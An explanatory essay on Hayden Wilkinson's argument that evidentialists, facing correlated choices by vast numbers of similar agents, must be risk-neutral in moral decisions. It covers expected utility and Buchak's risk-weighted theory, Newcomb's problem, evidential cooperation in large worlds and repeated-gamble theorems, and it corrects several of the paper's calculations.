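# Can an evidentialist be risk-averse? Hayden Wilkinson's argument from correlated choices in a large world

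## Two questions about rational choice: risk and evidence

Normative decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. One dispute in the field, about risk, is whether it is reasonable to take a safe option when a gamble would do better on average. Another, about evidence, is whether an option is better for being a sign of good outcomes that it does nothing to cause. Most writers treat the two disputes separately. Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that they are connected, and that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory has to give up risk aversion when making moral decisions.

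In the paper's running example, several people are drowning and will die unless they are rescued. A rescuer can save one person for certain (option A) or spin a roulette wheel with 37 slots (option B). If the ball lands on 0, the rescuer saves a whole group; on any other number, everyone dies. In Wilkinson's introduction the group has 37 people, so each option saves one person on average. In his later sections it has 38, so B does slightly better on average. The extra person matters because the argument applies only to gambles that do strictly better on average.

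The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible moral values, each multiplied by its probability. If each life counts as 1, A has an expected value of 1 and B has 38/37, or about 1.03. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone and so must prefer B. Many people would hesitate to choose B, because it leaves everyone dead 36 times out of 37 and gains less than three hundredths of a life on average. A risk-averse agent prefers a safer option to some gambles of equal or higher expected value, and preferring A to B is an example.

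### Two models of risk aversion

Expected utility theory (EU) is the standard way to accommodate that preference. Under EU, an agent ranks options by their expected utility, and utility can be any increasing function of moral value, so equal increases in value need not bring equal increases in utility. If the function is concave, each further unit of value adds less utility than the one before. Wilkinson's example is u(v) = √v. Option A then has an expected utility of 1 and B has √38 × 1/37, or about 0.17, so A ranks well above B. With this function, the group would need more than 1,369 members for B to rank higher.

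Lara Buchak objects in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that explaining caution with a curved utility function conflates two reasons for playing safe. She imagines Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, and Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first but would rather have $50 guaranteed than risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. An EU theorist has to explain both preferences with a concave utility function, although such a function matches only how Alice values money.

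The curve also sometimes cannot predict the right choices, as preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 show. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function yields both preferences. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, the first preference requires 0.1 × u($5m) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1m). The second requires u($1m) to be greater than 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.1 × u($5m), and subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides shows that 0.1 × u($5m) must be less than 0.11 × u($1m).

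Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU) so that people with such preferences could count as rational. Besides utilities and probabilities, an agent has a risk function r, which transforms the probability of doing at least so well. List the possible utilities of an option O from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. Then:

REU(O) = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × r(P(O ≥ u₂)) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × r(P(O ≥ uₙ))

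The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each successive improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A convex r, such as r(p) = p², gives a merely probable improvement less weight than its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that an agent with such a function gives benefits proportionally less weight the smaller the portion of possible states in which they occur.

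One of Buchak's example gambles pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4, for an average of $2. Suppose an agent values money linearly and has r(p) = p². She is sure of $1. She has a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more, which adds (1/2)² × 1, and a 1/4 chance of a further $2, which adds (1/4)² × 2, so the gamble is worth $1.375 to her.

In the rescue, with utility equal to value and the same risk function, B scores 38 × (1/37)², about 0.03, against 1 for A. The square-root curve gave B a utility of 0.17, which corresponds to a value of about 0.03 lives, so both models treat B as equal to saving 0.03 of a life for certain. The two models agree exactly on any gamble between some prize and nothing, but they differ on gambles with more outcomes, such as the one Allais used. An agent who combines r(p) = p² with a square-root utility for money has both of the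 Allais preferences, and no utility curve alone could give her both.

Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have each argued against REU, claiming that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail, though she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. Wilkinson does not need to settle this dispute, because he aims his argument at risk-averse agents of both kinds.

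### Evidence and causation

The standard test case for the dispute about evidence is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take that box alone, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

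Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she evaluates each option using the probabilities of outcomes given that she chooses it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she takes only the opaque box, the probability that it holds the million is 0.99, and her expected payout is $990,000. If she takes both boxes, that probability is 0.01, and her expected payout is $11,000, so she should take only the opaque box.

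Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should compare options only by what choosing them would cause. The predictor has already acted, so her choice cannot change whether the million is in the box. The probability q that it is there is therefore the same for both options. Taking one box has an expected payout of q × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected payout $1,000 higher, so under CDT she should take both.

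Both views face objections. Causalists have to accept that people who follow their advice almost always leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave rich. Evidentialists have to explain why anyone should choose an act for the good news it brings, which David Lewis, a causalist, called an irrational policy of managing the news. Even weak evidence can sway an evidentialist when the stakes are lopsided. With these sums, she should take one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

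The puzzle also arises without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same split in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two isolated players who reason almost identically. Each gets $5 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $10 and leaves the other with nothing. A causalist defects, since defection pays more whatever the other player does. An evidentialist treats her own cooperation as a sign that the other player is cooperating too, so she compares roughly $5 with roughly $1 and cooperates. The other player is a correlated agent, meaning that one's own choice gives evidence about that agent's choice. Wilkinson's argument concerns enormous numbers of such agents, most of them very far away.

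### Why the two questions look independent

So far, it seems that both evidentialists and causalists could be either risk-neutral or risk-averse. They disagree about which probabilities an agent should use, while the dispute about risk is over how the agent should respond to those probabilities.

Newcomb's problem illustrates this. Suppose an evidentialist has the risk function r(p) = p² and values money linearly. One box scores 0.99² × 1,000,000, or 980,100, and two boxes score 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000, or 1,100, so she still takes one. A causalist with the same risk function still takes both, because the extra $1,000 is certain and r does not discount certain gains. In the rescue, by contrast, considered as a single isolated choice, evidentialists and causalists assign the same probabilities, because the decision to spin the wheel is no evidence about where the ball will land. The disagreement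 between A and B is therefore entirely about attitudes to risk.

Wilkinson considers one technical reason to suspect a link between the two questions. Decision theorists usually state CDT in Leonard Savage's formal framework and EDT in Richard Jeffrey's, and they have built most theories of risk aversion, including Buchak's, on Savage's. This pairing is only customary, so it doesn't show that evidentialists have no use for risk aversion. Philosophers have expressed EDT in Savage's framework and CDT in Jeffrey's, and H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley have developed an account of risk aversion within Jeffrey's, in which an agent may care about the chances of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Writers on EDT and CDT often assume risk neutrality without argument, which Wilkinson attributes to a wish for brevity or "a lack of imagination".

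### What Wilkinson claims

Wilkinson argues that this independence fails in practice. On his account, any decision theory that permits risk aversion, when applied with an evidentialist's probabilities, gives the same verdicts as expected value about which option is morally better. In outline, an evidentialist who chooses B thereby learns that a great many similar agents choose their own versions of B. Over so many repetitions, the gamble with the higher expected value almost surely does better, so even a risk-averse agent has no reason to avoid it. Wilkinson offers this as an argument for risk neutrality or, for readers who find risk neutrality deeply implausible, as an argument against EDT.

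*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* remains a working paper. The circulating version is dated November 2022 and includes an invitation to comment, and one footnote still has a placeholder for references. Wilkinson listed the paper as under review in a curriculum vitae from about 2023. PhilArchive has no later version, and its list of his works, which includes a book chapter from 2025, still has the paper as a manuscript. Some of the mathematics is more secure, because the companion paper that supplies the theorems, *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, has been published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

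Wilkinson's claim that evidentialists must be risk-neutral is also limited to moral decisions. He holds that a benefit or harm counts for as much far away as nearby, so someone asking which option is morally better must consider how things go for strangers in remote galaxies. Someone investing her own savings can ignore them, so the argument leaves her free to be as cautious as she likes. Wilkinson also assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it. Total utilitarians accept this, as do some people who give priority to the worse off. He expects similar results from theories based on averages or equality, because their verdicts come close to those of additive theories in worlds already full of value.

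A ranking of options as better and worse also doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. A rescuer might have promised to save a particular swimmer, or might be her father. Wilkinson's limited but reasonable reply is that people very plausibly ought to do whatever is best when they are simply helping others and no special tie or moral constraint applies.

EDT and risk aversion are logically compatible, so the qualification "in practice" is important. If the rescuer were the only decision-maker who would ever exist, she could be an evidentialist and still save the one person for certain. Wilkinson's conclusion depends on the claim that the actual universe contains a vast number of agents, quite possibly infinitely many, who face choices like hers and whose decisions are correlated with her own.

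## Why one choice stands for very many

Wilkinson presents his argument in running prose, but it has five premises:

1. Evidential decision theory is correct.
2. The world contains very many agents, perhaps infinitely many, who face similar moral choices.
3. An agent's own choice is evidence about what those other agents choose.
4. When we compare options morally, distant effects count as much as near ones, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it.
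5. Over enough repetitions, the option with the higher expected value almost surely does better, so even a risk-averse agent prefers it.

Wilkinson uses *causal prospect* to mean the possible values that one agent's own action could bring about, together with their probabilities. If premises 1 to 4 hold, the rescuer has to compare very many repetitions of A's causal prospect with very many repetitions of B's.

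### How many other agents there are

Wilkinson supports premise 2 with cosmology. Standard versions of the flat-lambda model, a widely accepted account of a universe with a positive cosmological constant, imply that the universe is infinite in space and time and contains infinitely many identical instances of every local physical phenomenon. Inflationary cosmology implies the same, and Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection makes it likely.

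The condition that matters, as stated in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021), is that every physically possible configuration of matter occurs in infinitely many regions. Infinite volume alone would not be enough, since most of it could be empty. In a universe that meets the condition, infinitely many exact copies of the rescuer face the same drowning people and the same wheel.

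If the universe is finite, the other agents must come largely from the future. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimates that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length, and that the future could contain 10³⁴ life-years if life spreads beyond Earth, or 10⁵⁴ if it becomes mostly digital. These are estimates of what is possible, and only some of those people would face a choice like the rescuer's. An infinite universe avoids that difficulty, because it would contain copies of the rescuer who face the same choice she does.

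### Whether the choice adds any evidence

The most natural objection to premise 3 is the tickle defence, which evidentialists developed for medical versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, so EDT seems to require abstaining, although abstaining would protect nobody. Ellery Eells and Arif Ahmed have replied that the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke. Someone who notices this desire already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. An evidentialist can therefore smoke.

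The same defence could undo Wilkinson's argument. If the rescuer can already infer from her urge to gamble how remote agents will act, she learns nothing more about them by spinning the wheel. She should expect the same number of them to spin whether or not she does. She then faces a single isolated choice, in which an evidentialist may be as cautious as anyone else.

Wilkinson answers that similar agents share desires and also respond to them in similar ways, and that the rescuer learns how she responds only by choosing. Remote agents' choices depend heavily on how they respond to their desires, but in the medical case, whether a smoker has the lesion does not depend on how she responds to her craving.

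It is harder to say how much evidence the choice itself still provides. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a thread of informal posts, describes an evidentialist as conditioning on everything relevant she knows, including her own reasoning about the decision. The more of that reasoning the rescuer has already observed, the less her choice can reveal. But until she decides, she doesn't know how her deliberation will end, and neither does an exact copy of her. However well she knows her own thinking so far, how it ends is still excellent evidence of how the copy's will end. Her choice could add little evidence about a stranger who shares only a few of her habits of thought.

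### Weak links and inverted links

Even slight evidence about what other agents will do is enough in principle. Suppose a remote agent will spin with probability p if the rescuer spins, and with probability q if she plays safe. Spinning saves 1/37 of a life more on average than playing safe, so the expected number of lives this agent saves is (p − q)/37 higher if the rescuer spins. If p exceeds q by one percentage point, that is about 0.00027 of a life per agent, or some 2,700 lives across ten million agents. The gain shrinks as the link between the choices weakens, but it stays positive as long as p is greater than q.

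Wilkinson assumes that weakly correlated agents follow the rescuer's choice with a probability above one half, which is a stricter condition than he needs. An agent who is 6% likely to spin if the rescuer spins, and 5% likely if the rescuer doesn't, still adds to the case for spinning.

Weaker links raise the number of agents required. The average advantage of B grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the typical chance variation grows with the square root of that number. A link one hundredth as strong therefore requires roughly ten thousand times as many agents before the advantage stands out from the chance variation. This could matter in a finite world, though not in an infinite one.

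It also matters whether the links are independent. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections, uses an illustration from Caspar Oesterheld, one of MacAskill's co-authors. If you draw a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be nearly certain of drawing many blue ones, even though any single ball is probably not blue. Likewise, someone with a small, independent chance of being linked to each remote agent can be confident of being linked to many. She can't be confident if either all the links hold or none do, because she then has a small chance of being linked to everyone and a large chance of being linked to no one.

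Some agents might be anti-correlated with the rescuer, so that her spinning is evidence that they choose the safe option. If a fraction m of the linked agents are anti-correlated, and all the links are equally strong, the net effect is (1 − 2m) times what it would be if none were. At 40%, a fifth of the effect remains, and at 50% none does. Above 50% the effect reverses, and Wilkinson accepts that even someone who cares only about expected value should then pick the option with the worse causal prospect.

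Wilkinson grants that we cannot learn from cosmology whether correlated or anti-correlated agents are more common, so he relies on induction. The rescuer knows of one agent who reasons exactly as she does, herself, and of many others who reason in fairly similar ways. These people often choose differently from her, but her choosing an option is not a reason to expect them to reject it. If most agents elsewhere were anti-correlated with her, she would be in a surprisingly special position, and Wilkinson thinks it rational to assume that she is not.

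The sample is narrow, since everyone she has met belongs to one species. But anti-correlation is a stranger trait than disagreement. Someone who always plays safe is uncorrelated with the rescuer, because they do the same thing whatever she does. An anti-correlated agent has to be more likely to play safe when the rescuer spins and more likely to spin when she plays safe, and it is hard to see what would produce many such agents.

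### Agents who reason alike and want the opposite

A more plausible threat comes from agents who reason as the rescuer does but whose goals oppose hers. MacAskill and colleagues describe such an agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the money goes to charity. The transparent box holds $10,000, the opaque box may hold $20,000, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is better by $9,600. They then add an evil twin, whose choice is perfectly correlated with yours. He plays for half the sums and gives his winnings to an anti-charity that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Your taking one box is now evidence that he does too, so the advantage falls to $4,800.

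There might be as many evil twins as good ones. Evolution plausibly favours certain ways of reasoning because they help agents get what they want, but it has no obvious tendency to favour the rescuer's values. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any set of goals. If good and evil twins are equally common, the good and bad news about what distant twins do cancels out in expectation.

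In reply to a similar worry, MacAskill and colleagues argue that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that any imbalance among so many agents would make the stakes under EDT very high. That is true of the actual numbers, but an evidentialist has to decide using her own credences. If she has no idea which way the imbalance goes, her choice is neither good nor bad news on average.

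An even balance of good and evil twins would work against Wilkinson's argument, although neither paper makes this point. Suppose the rescuer has a million good twins and a million evil twins, and each evil twin chooses between killing one person for certain and killing 38 with probability 1/37. If she plays safe, the twins' effects cancel exactly and the total is one life saved. If she spins, the average total is 38/37 of a life, but the standard deviation is about 8,700 lives. The twins greatly increase the risk of spinning, but its average gain over playing safe is still only 1/37 of a life. A risk-averse rescuer would therefore have more reason to play safe than if she were alone in the universe.

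There are reasons to expect that agents who reason like the rescuer more often share her values than hold the opposite ones, which favours Wilkinson's argument. She knows of at least one agent who combines her reasoning with her values, and of none who combines it with the opposite values. An exact physical copy of her would also share her values, so an agent with opposite values could only be an approximate copy. Most agents with alien goals would presumably be indifferent to human-like lives rather than bent on ending them, so their choices would not affect the argument, apart from any side effects.

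Work on a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), supports the same conclusion. ECL is the proposal that people who accept EDT, or a similar theory, should compromise with the values of similar reasoners elsewhere, since doing so is evidence that those reasoners will compromise too. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans do. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This weakens the case for ECL, which depends on correlations between agents with different values, but it supports Wilkinson's argument, which needs most of the correlations to be between agents who share values.

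Jim Buhler argues more fully for a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, though he warns that the piece, written in 2023, may not reflect his current opinions. Buhler thinks that two agents' decisions are usually linked because the agents share an origin, such as similar genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually share an ancestor. He thinks a shared origin shapes values as well. But he also thinks such links are fragile. A person's mood, or who happens to tell her something, might be enough to break the link between her and a slightly different version of herself. If he is right, good and evil twins are both rare, and a finite world may contain too few good ones.

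In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden gives a reason to expect more links than this. When someone adopts an abstract rule for reasons that don't mention her situation, her choice may be evidence about many agents in quite different situations. If a rescuer spins because she has adopted a general policy on risk, her choice might be evidence about far more agents than if she spins on a whim. But more of those agents would have values unlike hers.

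### Whether distant lives count, and add up

Premise 4 combines impartiality and additivity, and the argument depends less on additivity than on impartiality. Averageists, who judge outcomes by average welfare, reject additivity, but the rescue doesn't change how many people ever live (setting aside descendants). The average is then the total divided by a fixed number, so averageists and total utilitarians rank the outcomes the same way. When a choice creates people, adding one person with welfare w to N people whose average is a changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). If N is enormous, one addition barely alters a or N, so the contributions of several additions very nearly add up.

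Egalitarian views behave similarly, because how much one person adds to inequality depends mostly on how her welfare compares with that of a vast background population. Wilkinson relies here on work by Tarsney and Thomas. The agreement is only approximate, however. Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the values of someone who cares about average well-being across the whole multiverse are not additive. The approximation is weakest when correlated agents create a sizeable share of all people, since together they can shift the average.

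The rescuer could escape the argument more effectively by rejecting impartiality. Suppose she gives each successive agent, in order of distance, 90% as much weight as the one before. Even with infinitely many agents, the weighted total would then average out only about as much as 19 equally weighted rescues would, and in 19 spins there is a 59% chance that the ball never lands on 0. She could easily remain risk-averse in such a case. But she would have to hold that a death matters less because it happens far away, and Wilkinson, citing Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit, thinks that position is difficult to defend. A milder discount would not help her much, since it would leave many more rescues with significant weight.

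### Someone unsure between EDT and CDT

Most decision theorists favour CDT, so many readers will doubt premise 1. MacAskill and colleagues argue that correlated agents give even doubters a reason to act as evidentialists. In their main case, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking only the opaque box is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by 1 life under CDT. If correlated agents face the same problem, the advantage under EDT grows, but the advantage under CDT stays at 1 life because the chooser has no causal influence on them.

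MacAskill and colleagues propose hedging, which means giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake under it. One way to hedge is to multiply the stakes under each theory by one's credence in it. With only 1% credence in EDT, it takes 1,025 correlated agents to make taking one box the better choice when the chooser's decision raises each agent's probability of doing the same by only one percentage point. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with a case in which the opaque box may hold a million cures and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Even people who lean towards CDT may feel they should leave the gum.

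This does not yet apply to risk-averse people, because MacAskill and colleagues define EDT and CDT as ways of maximising expected value, so both theories favour spinning the wheel. Together with Wilkinson's paper, theirs suggests that the Wager can be extended to a risk-averse person who is unsure which theory is right, although the inference appears in neither paper.

Suppose a rescuer has the risk function r(p) = p² and utility equal to value. Under CDT, if she treats the results of everyone else's choices as fixed, playing safe is better by about 0.97 of a life. Under EDT, with 100,000 perfectly correlated agents, the same risk function favours spinning by about 1,600 lives. If she has 1% credence in EDT and weights the stakes by her credences, she should spin, because the weighted stakes are 16 lives for spinning and 0.96 of a life for playing safe.

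She might instead apply her risk function to her uncertainty about decision theory as well. A 1% chance then gets a weight of 0.0001, so the 1,600 lives count as 0.16 and she chooses the safe option. But with about 450,000 correlated agents, spinning is again the better choice. Being cautious about the theories raises the number of agents required, but it avoids the conclusion for every number of agents only if she gives small probabilities no weight or her utility has an upper limit.

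The hedging is the weakest point of this extension, and MacAskill and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question. Someone unsure which decision theory is right will probably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also expresses discomfort with wagering on a theory one finds absurd just because the stakes would be high if it were true. Some philosophers think that under uncertainty one should follow the theory one finds most credible. On that view, a risk-averse rescuer who is 60% confident in CDT can still save the one person for certain.

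## From many repetitions to risk neutrality

According to premise 5 of Wilkinson's argument, over enough independent trials, even a risk-averse agent prefers the option with the higher expected value. Economists and philosophers have argued over versions of this claim since the 1960s, mostly about the bets one person takes over a lifetime.

### The long run of a single life

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. The series gains $5,000 on average and has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending in a loss, but Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called the colleague's reasoning a fallacy. He proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth reachable during the series must also refuse the series.

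Buchak's theory can accommodate the colleague's preferences. Thoma (2019) works through his case in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money. One toss is worth −100 + (1/2)² × 300, or −$25, but any series of three or more tosses is worth more than zero. A hundred tosses are worth about $4,155 (Thoma's figure, $4,004.56, is slightly too low).

Thoma uses this result to argue against Buchak. People constantly face small gambles, such as whether to take an unreliable train to work. Someone who evaluates a lifetime of them together will choose almost as if she had no risk function, so it is unclear what REU adds to the ordinary theory.

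The argument needs a rule that connects the whole series to each choice within it. Thoma assumes resolute choice, on which an agent picks the best overall plan at the outset and carries it out, even when a step looks unattractive by itself. Under the main rival, sophisticated choice, an agent predicts her own later choices and works backwards from them. If Samuelson's colleague chose this way, he would refuse the last toss when he came to it. Foreseeing this, he would treat the second-last toss as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. He would refuse all hundred, although at the start he would have paid thousands of dollars to commit himself to accepting them.

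Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes a similar argument about moral decisions, such as an official's choice between saving 400 of 1,000 patients for certain and a 50% chance of saving all 1,000. Zhao also looks beyond a single life to other people's decisions, and proposes that everyone should follow the rule whose general adoption would give the best prospect. One might object that the official can't alter what other officials do, and may prefer the certain option whatever they choose. Zhao replies that the official would then be making an unjustified exception of himself.

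An evidentialist needs neither resolute choice nor Zhao's moral rule. When the rescuer spins the wheel, she learns that her copies are spinning too. She makes only one decision, so she has no later chance to abandon the plan. She also cannot take the others' choices as given, because under EDT the probabilities she assigns to them depend on her own choice.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* argues that the single-life arguments fail. A person makes a limited number of decisions in a lifetime, and some of the most important come only once. Wilkinson's examples include Harry Truman's decision whether to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. The stakes of one decision can be high enough that a moderately cautious person still chooses the safer option, however many small gambles lie ahead. Correlated agents remove this obstacle,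 since distant copies of Borlaug would face a decision with the same stakes as his.

### A thousand rescues

Write O×n for n independent repetitions of an option O, with their values added together. Wilkinson states two theorems about any options L and M where L has the strictly higher expected value:

- **Theorem 1.** Under EU, L×n ranks above M×n for every large enough n, provided that the agent's absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls as value increases.
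- **Theorem 2.** Under REU with utility equal to value, the same is true provided that the risk function r is continuous.

Absolute risk aversion is −u″(v)/u′(v). It measures how sharply the utility curve bends at v, relative to its slope there.

When the rescue is repeated n = 1,000 times, playing safe saves exactly 1,000 people. If the wheel is spun each time instead, the ball lands on 0 about 27 times on average, so the expected number saved is about 1,027, with a standard deviation of about 195. For the utility function √v, the safe total has a utility of √1,000, or about 31.6, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 31.9. A rescuer with this function therefore prefers a thousand spins to a thousand safe rescues, although she would refuse a single spin for a group of 38. Her preference switches at about 360 repetitions.

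The risk function r(p) = p² gives a different result. The probability that two independent runs both save at least v people is the square of the probability that one run does. An agent with this risk function, and utility equal to value, therefore scores a gamble at the expected value of the lower of two independent results. With this many spins the total is roughly normally distributed, and the lower of two draws from a normal distribution averages its mean minus its standard deviation divided by √π:

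REU(B×1,000) ≈ 1,027 − 195/√π ≈ 917

That is less than 1,000, so she still plays safe. Wilkinson writes that both theories favour the gamble at 1,000 repetitions, but that is wrong for this risk function. Over n repetitions, the average advantage of spinning is n/37, and the deduction for risk is about 6.16 × √n/√π. The advantage exceeds the deduction only once n reaches about 16,500.

His companion paper contains a similar slip. It considers a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and taking a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101. Wilkinson reports that an agent with r(p) = p² prefers the repeated gamble from 11 repetitions onwards, but the correct number is about 321,000. The repeated gamble's risk-weighted value first exceeds 1 at 11 repetitions, so he seems to have compared it with one safe cure instead of eleven.

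These corrections change how many agents the argument needs, but they don't affect Theorem 2, because the gamble is still preferred once there are enough repetitions. More cautious agents need more repetitions before they switch to the gamble. With r(p) = p⁴, the rescuer would need about 55,000.

For any finite number of agents, then, some risk attitudes will still favour the safe option. Wilkinson also lists cases in which no finite number is enough to make the risky option preferable. In one, the two options have equal expected values. If the group has 37 people, spinning has no higher expected value to offset the deduction for risk, so the cautious rescuer plays safe at every n. In another, the risk function jumps at certainty. Suppose that r(p) = 0.9p for every probability below 1, while r(1) = 1. Then n spins score 0.9 × 38n/37, or about 0.92n, which is always less than n.

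Constant absolute risk aversion, as in u(v) = 1 − e^(−v), has the same effect. The expected utility of n independent rescues is 1 minus the nth power of a fixed number, which is about 0.37 for playing safe and 0.97 for spinning. Since 0.37 is smaller than 0.97, its nth power is also smaller, so playing safe has the higher expected utility for every n. Wilkinson accepts that, because of such cases, the finite version of his argument does not rule out risk aversion.

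### A gap in Theorem 1

The theorem is also too broad as stated. Consider u(v) = −e^(−v) − e^(−2v). Its absolute risk aversion is (1 + 4e^(−v))/(1 + 2e^(−v)), which falls strictly as v increases, so the theorem should apply. But the expected utilities are:

EU(A×n) ≈ −0.368ⁿ − 0.135ⁿ

EU(B×n) ≈ −0.973ⁿ − 0.973ⁿ

The first is closer to zero at every n, so A always ranks higher. In his proof, Wilkinson treats each repeated option as almost certain to deliver its average, and assumes that the difference in utility between the two averages does not shrink towards zero. With this function it does, and faster than the probability of a bad run of spins. The example is also a counterexample to extending Theorem 2 to curved utility functions, because EU is the special case of REU in which r(p) = p.

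The economic literature on Samuelson's fallacy contains better conditions. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, compares how fast utility falls as losses grow with how fast the probability of those losses shrinks as the bets accumulate. Ross, in *Adding Risks*, had earlier identified a class of utility functions with which an agent accepts any long enough series of favourable bets. As Zhao states the condition, utility must fall more slowly than exponentially as losses grow.

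Zhao relies on this condition to compare one series of gambles with another, but it is too weak for that because it restricts only how an agent values losses. The rescue involves no losses, since the worst outcome is saving no one. Suppose a rescuer's utility for an outcome of value v is v when v is negative and 1 − e^(−v) otherwise. She meets Ross's condition but still prefers A to B at every n.

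*The assessment of large compounds of independent gambles* (Hellwig 1995) gives a sufficient condition that does cover comparisons, which is that absolute risk aversion approaches zero as wealth grows without bound in either the positive or the negative direction. For the square-root function, absolute risk aversion is 1/(2v), which approaches zero as v grows, but in the counterexample absolute risk aversion falls only to 1.

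Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that an agent whose risk aversion falls as wealth rises may still accept one bet and refuse a series of them. He considers a standard utility function, −1/W, where W is the agent's wealth, and Samuelson's bet, a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. An agent needs at least $401 to accept one toss and at least $1,103 to accept eleven, so someone with $1,000 would accept one but refuse eleven. Part of the reason is that the utility of having nothing is minus infinity, and a longer series can bring an agent closer to ruin.

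Few people would want the risk attitudes that fail Hellwig's condition in the rescue case. Someone with the counterexample's utility function would save one person for certain rather than take a 74% chance of saving everyone on Earth. The much milder function 1 − e^(−v/500) also favours A at every n, but someone with it would still save 2,000 people for certain rather than take a 98% chance of saving everyone. The gap in Theorem 1 therefore matters more to Wilkinson's claim that every risk attitude must give way to risk neutrality than to that claim's application to moderately cautious people.

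### Infinitely many rescuers

Wilkinson's stronger argument assumes that the number of correlated agents is infinite. He can't simply extend the theorems to this case, because what is true at every finite stage may fail at infinity. If we keep doubling the width of a square and halving its height, its area never changes, but infinitely many steps would leave only a line, which has no area. The rescuer also can't compare the total number of survivors, since infinitely many people survive whichever option she and her copies choose.

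Wilkinson instead uses a principle called Expansionism. To compare two worlds, it subtracts the second world's value from the first's within a distance r of a starting point in space and time. The first world is better if, for every starting point, there is some distance beyond which this difference is always positive, and the worlds are equally good if, for every starting point, there is some distance beyond which it is always exactly zero.

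Suppose that the rescuers occupy the same places whether they all spin or all play safe, and that everything else is equal. In a region with n rescuers, of whom K win, the spinning world leads by 38K − n lives. By the strong Law of Large Numbers, K/n approaches 1/37 with probability 1 as the region grows, so the average lead approaches 1/37 of a life per rescuer. Since this limit is positive, with probability 1 there is some distance beyond which the spinning world is always ahead. The weak law would not be enough, because it implies only that a lead is very likely at any one large distance.

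The lead must also hold from every starting point, a step that Wilkinson passes over quickly. Moving the starting point changes which rescuers lie near the edge of the region. If rescuers are spread fairly evenly through the universe, the share of them near the edge shrinks toward zero as the region grows. They can't cancel a lead that grows in proportion to the total number of rescuers, so the result holds from every starting point at once.

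One of the rescuer's two options now turns out better with probability 1. A dominance principle requires her to choose it, whatever her attitude to risk. A utility curve can change how much better one outcome is than another, but not which is better. A risk function discounts improvements that might not happen, but this improvement is certain and r(1) = 1, so the function discounts nothing here. The requirement applies even to the agents who would play safe at every finite n.

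Zhao points out that an event with probability 1 is not quite certain. A fair coin could land tails forever, and every rescuer in the universe could lose. The dominance principle must therefore ignore possibilities with probability zero, as EU and REU both do. More strangely, the result requires some agents to switch preferences suddenly. A rescuer with u(v) = 1 − e^(−v) prefers to play safe with a million copies, or any larger finite number, but must prefer to spin when the number is infinite. She might reasonably ask why Expansionism should override a preference she would keep however large the finite number of copies.

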